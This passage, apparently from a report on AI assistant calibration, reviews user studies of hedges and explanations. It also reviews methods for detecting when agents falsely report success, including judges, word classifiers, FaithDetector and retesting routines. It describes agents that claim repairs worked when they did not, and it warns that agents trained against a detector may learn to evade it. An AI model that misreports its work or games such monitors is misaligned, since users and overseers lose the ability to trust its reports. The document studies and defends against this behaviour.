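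In the second part, another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in stated confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure"). They gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra text didn't help people recognise wrong answers, since their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was. If technical help works the same way, a detailed account of why a fix should work could reassure users without helping them judge whether it will.

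Steyvers and colleagues then used these responses to simulate an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. A user who learns that a repair is doubtful may not know a better one, but she can still back up her files first or call a technician.

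*Relying on the Unreliable* found that people relied heavily on answers whether or not the answers explicitly expressed certainty. An assistant that says "The driver is out of date" may therefore convince a user about as well as one that says "I'm certain the driver is out of date".

### What a hedge changes

Kim and colleagues measured how hedges affect people's decisions. Their 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw the same answers from an AI search engine, half of them wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

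| Group | Final answers that matched the AI's | Correct final answers | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – | – |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.80 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy by nine points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Participants rated the system's general trustworthiness about the same, at 3.90 out of 5 without hedges and 3.86 with first-person ones, so a questionnaire about trust alone would not have detected the change in their behavior.

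Because the AI was right on exactly half of the questions, we can also roughly estimate from the table which answers people stopped accepting. With first-person hedges, acceptance of wrong answers fell from about 67% to 52%, while acceptance of right answers stayed above 90%. These figures are approximate because the table's averages come from a statistical model, but they fit Kim and colleagues' conclusion that people accepted fewer wrong answers.

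The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by making people more careful. Participants in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both kinds of answer (76% and 74%), so the hedges may have made them more careful with the unhedged answers too.

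Seeing an AI answer affected how often people checked far more than the answer's wording did. People without the AI searched the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers. The group without the AI was also more accurate and took less time. Access to an AI that was right more often might have improved accuracy instead.

### Marking the doubtful part

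A single hedge doesn't show the user which part of an answer to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared more and less detailed ways of showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

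Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their final answers. The diagram also made people less likely to search the internet or check the links, perhaps because they relied on its scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

This is a reason to be cautious about attaching a separate probability to each claim in a repair. A user who reads "permission missing: 95%" may feel that someone has already checked. But the experiment can't establish that the level of detail caused the differences, because the displays also looked different and calculated uncertainty differently. The word shading came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from the model's stated estimates.

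Marking a wrong answer as uncertain can prompt users to check it. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an AI search tool reported far too little cargo space for a large SUV. People seldom asked a follow-up question when they saw only the number, but were more likely to ask one when a colour marked it as uncertain.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that cues flagging likely errors can direct programmers' attention to them, but in one of the studies it cites, highlighting code by token probability didn't change programmers' behaviour.

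### Code reviews with more and less explanation

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) measured both stated trust and behaviour in 34 people who could program, including students and professional developers. Each participant saw nine proposed changes to a public Python project. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change, and the participant then decided whether to accept it.

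Each participant saw three changes with only the recommendation, three with a list of reasons, and three with the reasons plus detailed explanations linked to particular lines of code. After each set of three, they filled in a questionnaire about trust.

| What the participant saw | Stated trust (1–5) | Decisions that followed the AI (of 102) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 68 (67%) |
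| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 91 (89%) |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 79 (77%) |

Participants said they trusted the AI most when it gave the fullest explanations, but they agreed with it most often when it gave only reasons. Neither difference between these two conditions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There is firmer evidence that, compared with no explanation, full explanations raised stated trust and reasons alone raised agreement.

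Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations gave people more to disagree with. Every written comment that questioned the AI's reasoning came from the condition with full explanations. One participant found the AI's argument plausible but thought it contradicted the recommendation to reject a change, and accepted the change.

That kind of scrutiny would be valuable if some of the advice were wrong, but in this experiment the AI's recommendation always matched what the project had actually done with the change. By that standard every disagreement was a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether full explanations help people catch bad advice. A programming error also made some code changes appear more often in one condition than in another, which could have affected the results. The researchers varied how much the AI explained, not how confident it sounded, so the results provide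 little evidence about the effect of claims like "this will definitely work".

### What programmers leave unchecked

Users who know about a risk may still not check for it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched them complete security-related coding tasks with an AI agent. None mentioned security in their first request to the agent, including those who had just described the relevant dangers. They also trusted routine and security-critical code about equally, although mistakes in security-critical code can do far more damage.

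With only 15 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the same developers would have been more careful without AI. In an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, cited by Bappy and colleagues, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other studies found little or no difference in security. All three studies tested older assistants, which mostly suggested code instead of carrying out whole tasks.

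Some interventions change what people check. Serafini and colleagues found that developers often accepted insecure AI suggestions, such as an outdated hashing method, but that security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. Other studies have reduced overreliance by showing people several AI answers that may disagree, or by making them work on a problem before seeing the AI's answer. Someone with a broken computer may not want to make the extra effort that the second method requires.

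### How trust changes with use

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students who were learning to use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. About half had never used it. The students first attended an 80-minute class in which the instructor explained how Copilot works and showed examples of correct and incorrect output, and they tried it on a small task. They then had ten days to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

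| Change in the student's trust | After the class | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49% | 39% |
| Stayed the same | 34% | 24% |
| Decreased | 17% | 37% |

Students' early trust in Copilot didn't always last. Among the 35 students whose trust rose after the class, 49% reported a further rise after the project and 40% reported a fall. Students whose trust rose after the project most often mentioned correct code, while those whose trust fell often mentioned incorrect code. More than half of those whose trust fell also said that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do parts of the work. One student had to find the right file by hand "after attempting to ask it for the solution many times".

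These changes mostly cancelled out, so average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only from 2.96 out of 5 before the class to 3.15 after the project. Students' agreement that they knew what Copilot would do next because they understood how it behaves rose much more, from 2.59 to 3.58 during the class alone. The researchers didn't test whether the students could predict its behavior. The study had no comparison group, and it measured what students said about their trust but didn't measure how carefully they checked the code.

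Experienced engineers also keep checking. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed engineers at two points in time, and both times they described supervising and verifying the assistant's work as a continuing part of their job.

### After a broken promise

In a single session, an assistant may succeed early, promise a fix that fails, apologise and then make another promise. A simple calculation shows how much each of these should affect the user's trust. Suppose the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be good, with fixes that work 90% of the time, or poor, with fixes that work 40% of the time. Both kinds promise success before every fix and apologise after every failure.

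| What has happened | Chance that the assistant is good | Chance that its next fix works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 65% |
| The first fix works | 69% | 75% |
| It promises that a second fix will work, but the fix fails | 27% | 54% |
| It apologises | 27% | 54% |
| It promises that a third fix will work | 27% | 54% |
| The third fix fails | 6% | 43% |

The apology and the promises don't change the figures, because a poor assistant would have said the same things. They would be informative only if good and poor assistants apologised or promised at different times. The calculation treats every fix as equally difficult, although later fixes tend to fail more often.

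People may respond to an apology anyway. Bappy and colleagues summarise a study by Pareek and colleagues that compared ways of repairing trust after an AI made a mistake. Updating the model restored trust most effectively, while denying the mistake tended to deepen distrust. An assistant usually can't update its model in the middle of a repair, but it may come closest by changing how it works, for example by running a test it skipped the first time. This would also give the user a better reason than an apology to trust the next fix. But an assistant that regains her trust without becoming more reliable could lead her to skip a check she needs.

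The experiments with medical questions and code reviews gave people a series of separate problems, so they can't show how someone reacts when an assistant fails twice to fix the same fault. In logs of real coding sessions, users often stay annoyed after their first objection, but the logs don't show whether they then check more or give up. To find out, researchers could have an assistant fail to fix the same fault in every session and vary only what it writes next: only an apology, a new promise, or an explanation of its mistake with a test of the new diagnosis. They would then record whether users try the next fix, what they check first, and how this changes when the next fix is bad.

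### Feeling faster

Users can also misjudge whether an assistant is helping them. Robbes and colleagues report that software developers in a 2025 trial by METR believed an AI coding tool had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with it.

The developers accepted less than 44% of the tool's code and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code. The tool had limited abilities, and the developers worked alongside it instead of handing over whole tasks, so the 19% slowdown shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current agents. Results with older assistants also varied. In an earlier experiment, 95 programmers built a simple web server, taking 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it.

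METR's trial measured how well developers judged the tool's benefit but didn't vary how confident the tool sounded, so confident wording may not have contributed to their mistake. Another possible reason is that people notice the suggestions they accept more than the time they spend on the rest. A study of about 2,000 Copilot users, which Robbes and colleagues also cite, found that the share of suggestions users accepted was the best predictor of how productive they felt. In another experiment, participants failed at more tasks with Copilot than with ordinary code completion but still preferred Copilot.

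Someone repairing a home computer could make the same mistake if the assistant always has another fix to suggest. Each suggestion can feel like progress, even when the session has already taken longer than calling a technician would have. METR's trial didn't address whether people misjudge repairs as badly as the developers misjudged their coding time.

### When doubt makes users reject correct help

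Warnings do harm when they lead people to reject right answers. Suppose a hedge makes people six percentage points less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. For every additional wrong answer they reject, they also reject one additional right answer if the assistant is right half the time, and nine if it is right 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues used an AI that was wrong half the time, so their experiment was unusually favourable to hedging.

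Their participants did not seem to reject many more right answers, perhaps because they could look things up. But those who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, and one said it was too "non-committal" to trust. Someone who stops using an assistant for this reason also loses its correct answers, and an experiment that makes people read every answer can't measure that loss.

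Checking can also be wasted effort. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), a developer didn't trust a link from ChatGPT and searched for the page on Google, although the link was correct. That takes little effort, but a user who rejects a correct repair could spend hours on further troubleshooting or pay for a technician.

Users would lose more if the assistant withheld doubtful answers altogether. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding answers would have to discard more than half of its correct ones. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them right, the user would get at most about 37 right answers and two wrong ones. She would avoid 23 wrong answers but lose at least 38 right ones. The loss is this large because models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well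 enough.

A user who gets a hedged answer can still decide what to do with it. But if the assistant writes the same "I'm not sure" before suggesting that she restart the router or erase the drive, she has to know for herself which is safe to try.

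## What makes an assistant's claims more accurate?

A remedy can improve an assistant's calibration, its ability to tell good fixes from bad ones (discrimination), or the accuracy of its final report, and improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others.

| Remedy | Calibration | Discrimination | Truth of the final report | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a reviewer to look for bugs | Better | Perhaps better for some models | Not tested | About twice the price per review |
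| Recalibrate from past results | Much better | No change | No effect | Recorded outcomes from similar tasks |
| Train on outcomes | Much better | Better at spotting hard tasks | Not tested | Thousands of attempts with known results |
| Check the report against the record | No effect | No effect | Finds many false claims | Labelled examples or a second model, and false alarms |
| Repeat the test that showed the fault | Not tested | Not tested | Probably better | Time, and sometimes the risk of causing the fault again |

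### Looking for bugs

When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs before rating a finished patch, calibration error (ECE) fell for all three models. The effect on AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separate correct patches from incorrect ones, was mixed. In the table, the first number in each pair is for ordinary reviewers and the second is for reviewers told to look for bugs.

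| Model | ECE | AUROC | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 73% → 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 77% → 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 61% → 47% | 27% |

The bug-hunting reviewers were still at least 20 points too optimistic on average. Their Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Stating the model's overall success rate for every patch would have produced better (lower) scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

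GPT's confidence estimates fell almost equally for good and bad patches. This brought them closer to the true success rate but wouldn't have made a user any better at choosing between two patches. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell further for failed patches, but the differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.09 and p = 0.18).

A lower estimate can still be useful. Someone who hears 35% instead of 73% is more likely to copy her files first or have a person check the patch. But Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past outcomes, is an easier way to get that benefit. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the estimates of GPT's ordinary reviewers, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug hunting. They don't say whether they fitted the curve on separate tasks. If they used the same 100 tasks, the 0.01 understates the error.

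Recalibration of this kind normally keeps the estimates in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. When the original estimates barely separate good patches from bad ones, most of the adjusted estimates will be close to the overall success rate. The fitted curve also goes out of date as agents change. A curve fitted when an agent repaired 35% of faults would produce forecasts that are far too low for a successor that repaired 70%.

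Kaddour and colleagues also combined each model's estimates from before and after the work. For GPT, taking the lower of the two gave an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher gave a worse ECE, 0.44, but the best AUROC of any method they tried, 0.68. With only 100 tasks, the ranking of methods is uncertain, but the most cautious estimates aren't necessarily the best at distinguishing successes from failures.

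Bug hunting raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, which is small compared with the cost of a failed repair. Recalibration costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to record how earlier repairs turned out.

### Training on the eventual result

Prompts and recalibration leave the model as it is. Hathidara instead trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, to state more accurate confidence while it played ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The training works as follows:

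1. The agent attempts a task six times. At every step it writes its next action and a number from 0 to 100, its confidence that this attempt will eventually succeed.
2. The game reports whether each attempt succeeded ($Y = 1$) or failed ($Y = 0$). Every step of the attempt gets that label, including the first.
3. Each stated confidence $c$, written as a fraction, earns a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$. If the agent was 80% confident at some step of an attempt that failed, it earns 0.36 for that step. It would have earned 0.96 by stating 20%.
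4. The training algorithm compares each attempt's outcome, and each step's reward $r$, with the averages for the six attempts. It then makes actions and confidence statements with a high total more likely:

$$A = (Y-\bar{Y}) + (r-\bar{r})$$

The first part rewards success at the task, and the second rewards accurate confidence. The confidence reward is one minus the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, so the agent gets the highest average reward by stating the true chance of success. This depends on squaring the error. The table compares this reward with one that doesn't square it, $1-|c-Y|$, for an attempt with a 60% chance of success.

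| Stated confidence | Expected Brier reward | Expected reward without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The Brier reward squares the gap between an agent's stated confidence and the outcome, so an agent that thinks it has a 60% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by stating 60%. If the gap weren't squared, the agent would do best by claiming certainty.

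Hathidara's full reward also includes a small bonus for well-formed answers and another for spreading out the confidence values. In two of the four versions, the second bonus favours values near 50%, which shifts the stated confidence that earns the most reward. For an attempt with a 6% chance of success, that confidence works out to about 18%. Average confidence was indeed higher in these two versions (16%) than in the other two (8%).

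*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves that multiplying the confidence for each step to get the confidence for the whole attempt can fail even when each step's confidence is perfectly calibrated, because the steps may not be independent. Hathidara avoids this problem by training confidence on the result of the whole attempt rather than on whether each step was correct.

### What the training improved

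Much of the fall in expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, came from adjusting the agent's confidence to a low success rate. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

Discrimination also improved somewhat. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A control agent, which Hathidara rewarded only for completing the task and writing its confidence in the right format, showed no clear gain on either measure. The agent completed about a fifth of its attempts both before and after training, so its forecasts improved without its play getting worse.

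The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. Early in an attempt, its AUROC for telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, which is not a reliable change. The training method may explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, every step gets the same label, and the agent learns to state low confidence on that task from the start. It learns nothing from those attempts about how good attempts differ from bad ones.

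In a second text game, TextWorld, training did improve the comparison between attempts at the same task over the first three steps, but only from slightly below chance (0.48) to about chance (0.51). Hathidara couldn't separate the confidence reward's effect there from the effect of learning to write the number in the right format.

An assistant trained this way would be better at declining hopeless repairs than at noticing when a feasible one has gone wrong. It is unknown whether this would carry over to real repairs, because Hathidara used small models in simulated worlds and trained each version only once.

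A training run took only about eight hours on one high-end graphics processor. It used 2,880 attempts, from 120 rounds of four tasks with six attempts each, and the game scored every attempt automatically. Getting that many attempts may be a bigger obstacle than computing time for technical help, because nobody has a comparable supply of broken home computers.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

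An earlier method scores single answers instead of long attempts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it, and then reason about how sure it was before stating a confidence $q$. Its reward was

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model might seem able to exploit this by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which avoids any penalty. But that earns nothing. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected reward is

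$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

The average reward rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer with an honest probability. The proof doesn't extend to every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, for a reward of zero.

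Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They compared it with the same model trained only to answer correctly.

| | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, trained only for correctness | 0.37 | 0.50 | 63% |
| HotpotQA, trained for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.69 | 62% |
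| Six other question sets, trained only for correctness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 54% |
| Six other question sets, trained for correctness and calibration | 0.21 | 0.68 | 56% |

The new reward improved both discrimination and calibration, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, discrimination held up, but the stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 points. A developer who trained an assistant this way on programming problems should expect its stated confidence to be less accurate on network faults. The experiment also supports the view that training rewards contribute to overconfidence, since training only for correctness left the model worse calibrated on the other question sets than the original model.

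### Reading confidence from inside the model

Developers can also predict success from a model's internal state instead of relying on its own statements. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, gave three open coding models up to ten turns to complete tasks in Python, databases or the Linux command line. They recorded each model's internal state whenever it finished writing a command, averaged these states over each run, and reduced the average to 64 numbers. They then fitted a simple formula that predicts success from those numbers.

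Across the nine combinations of model and task type, the formula's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for recalibrated token probabilities. For DeepSeek-Coder on Python tasks, the recalibrated token probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated (ECE of 0.002) but barely better than chance at separating correct from incorrect outputs (AUROC of 0.52). The formula was less well calibrated (ECE of 0.04) but better at separating them (AUROC of 0.78).

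Reading these states adds little computation while the agent is running. However, the researchers needed 200 to 1,014 tasks with known outcomes for each type of task. They also needed access to the model's internals, which users of commercial assistants don't have. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Because each model made only one attempt per task, the formula may also have learned to recognise hard tasks, as Hathidara's agent did.

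### Asking another model whether the work succeeded

Better forecasts don't stop an agent from reporting success when its work has failed. Advani found that when a second model judged each finished run, it did little better than chance at telling false successes from real ones. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged customer-service runs under five prompts, and the best AUROC was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent hadn't seen, didn't raise that score.

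Confident wording misled the judges. Advani paired failed runs that ended in a claim of success with failed runs that ended in an admission of failure, and the judges rated the run with the claim as more complete about 70% to 82% of the time. But wording can't be the only problem, because Sonnet's AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message.

Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers on labelled runs to learn which words and word pairs in an agent's closing message tend to accompany false success. Their AUROC was about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in the training data. For the everyday app tasks, a classifier that saw only the sequence of actions reached 0.95 at telling false successes from honest failures. A typical warning sign was an agent that looked up a lot of information, changed nothing, and then reported success. In a repair, the equivalent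 would be an agent that reads the settings, doesn't change them, and reports that the problem is fixed.

Advani also reports that a classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13% when each flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the published percentages imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and nearly half of the judge's. If nearly half the runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most about a fifth of them. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

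At the 7% rate, a support desk that checked the 100 most suspicious of 1,000 runs would find about 50 false successes and miss about 20. The other 50 runs it checked would be false alarms. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds. But a classifier trained on airline runs did much worse on retail runs, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.69. Raising the AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83 took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind.

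A classifier that relies on wording is also easy to fool. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, both the classifiers and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. Newer models may be better judges than the ones Advani tested, the latest of which was Sonnet 4.5.

### Checking each claim against the record

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check individual claims instead of whole runs. It uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a work report and compare each with the record of what the agent did. Its instructions list the kinds of error the researchers had found in real reports, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of a program. It returns a verdict on each claim and the evidence for that verdict.

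For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and records and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both methods examined the same claims, which people had already labelled. The main score was macro-F1. For unfaithful claims, F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, with recall $R$, the share of unfaithful claims that get flagged:

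$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for accurate claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the simple request 80.42%. The next table shows what these results would mean for every 100 unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87 | 60 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 13 | 40 |
| Accurate claims flagged by mistake | 9 | 16 |

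In one report, the agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", where more items load as the user scrolls, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the false claim, but the simple request didn't. FaithDetector could also be too strict. It flagged a claim that installing some software had created a file because the agent hadn't checked for the file, even though the installation normally creates it.

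Even the simple request did reasonably well here, while Advani's judges barely beat chance. The newer model may explain some of the difference, but the task was also easier because the model only had to decide whether the record supported a claim, and people had labeled the claims using the same kind of record. If a repair fails for a reason that doesn't appear in the record, FaithDetector cannot detect it.

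Yang and colleagues don't give a running cost, but a leading model has to examine the record behind every report. Someone must also deal with the false alarms, and a person or the agent still has to correct any false claim that is flagged. The researchers haven't tested whether the warnings change what users do, and they caution that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it.

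### Observing the result

Checking the record can't replace a test that the agent never ran. Among the customer-service agents, only the telecom ones rarely made false claims, and their customers could see whether the device worked. An agent can get a similar check by reproducing the fault, making one change, and repeating the same test.

If a printer won't print a particular document, the agent should first try to print it and see it fail. If the document prints before any change, it will probably print afterwards too, and the second success wouldn't be evidence that the repair worked. The agent should then make one change, such as reinstalling the driver. If it also restarts the printer, a successful test will show that the printer works but not which change fixed it. Finally, it should print the same document again, because a different one might never have triggered the fault.

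A fault that comes and goes needs more than one test. If it appears in a fraction $f$ of tests, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass with the fault still there is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If a fault appears 30% of the time, a single test has a 70% chance of passing even if the repair did nothing. The chance of nine passes in a row without a working repair is below 5%, and any shorter run leaves it above 5%.

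There is little direct evidence on whether this routine makes agents' reports more accurate. Research on its separate parts mostly measures how many problems agents solve. According to *ReProAgent* (2026), software repair agents often write a test to reproduce a bug, but put limited effort into checking that it reproduces the bug the user reported. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) found that the value of such a test also depends on how the agent uses what happens when the test runs.

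Telling agents to write more tests doesn't seem to help them solve more problems. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared how agents usually behaved on 500 software problems with how they behaved when prompts encouraged or discouraged new test files. For each of four models, the number of problems solved changed by at most 13, and none of the changes was statistically significant. For three of the models, the prompts substantially changed how many calls or how much text the agent used.

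By default, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. This doesn't prove that testing is useless, because agents could still run the project's existing tests, and the new files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them. The experiment also didn't measure whether the agents that tested more gave more accurate reports.

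Information about how to reproduce a fault may likewise matter more for confirming a repair than for finding one. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and Bifolco (2026) removed different kinds of sentences from 441 bug reports and had agents built on three models attempt the repairs. The steps to reproduce the bug helped the agents less than sentences that pointed towards a repair. But without the steps to reproduce it, neither the agent nor the user can easily repeat the test that showed the fault.

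The routine requires two tests, where an agent might otherwise have run one or none. On a printer, the extra tests use a few sheets of paper. If a fault deletes files or takes down an office network, reproducing it on the real system could do more harm than a doubtful report, so the agent should work on a copy or state that it hasn't reproduced the fault.

### Rewriting "Fixed!"

In the invented backup session, the agent could have ended its work with "Fixed! Your backup is working again." If it had followed the routine, it could have written this instead:

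> I restored the backup program's permission to write to your external drive and changed nothing else. Before the change, a manual backup of your Documents folder stopped with "permission denied". After it, the same backup finished, and I opened two of the saved files. I haven't tested a full backup or the nightly schedule, or checked whether the drive has enough space. If tonight's backup stops with "permission denied" while the permission is still in place, my diagnosis of the nightly failures was wrong.

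This message can remain true even if tonight's backup fails. The backup might fail because the drive is full, which the assistant said it hadn't checked. If it fails with a second "permission denied" error, the user can infer that restoring the same permission again is unlikely to help and that the nightly backup may be running under a different account. If the assistant had just said "Fixed!", she would know only that it had been wrong.

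The detail doesn't guarantee honesty, but a checker can easily compare each of these statements with the record. If the agent says only "working again", the checker has to guess what it tested.

The longer message takes perhaps half a minute to read, which is too much after every small step but reasonable at the end of a repair. Adding every conceivable doubt would hide the useful part. Yang and colleagues propose testing for this by giving evaluators an overstated, an accurate and an overcautious report of the same work. An evaluator that penalised only false claims would give the overcautious report full marks, even if it left out work the agent had done.
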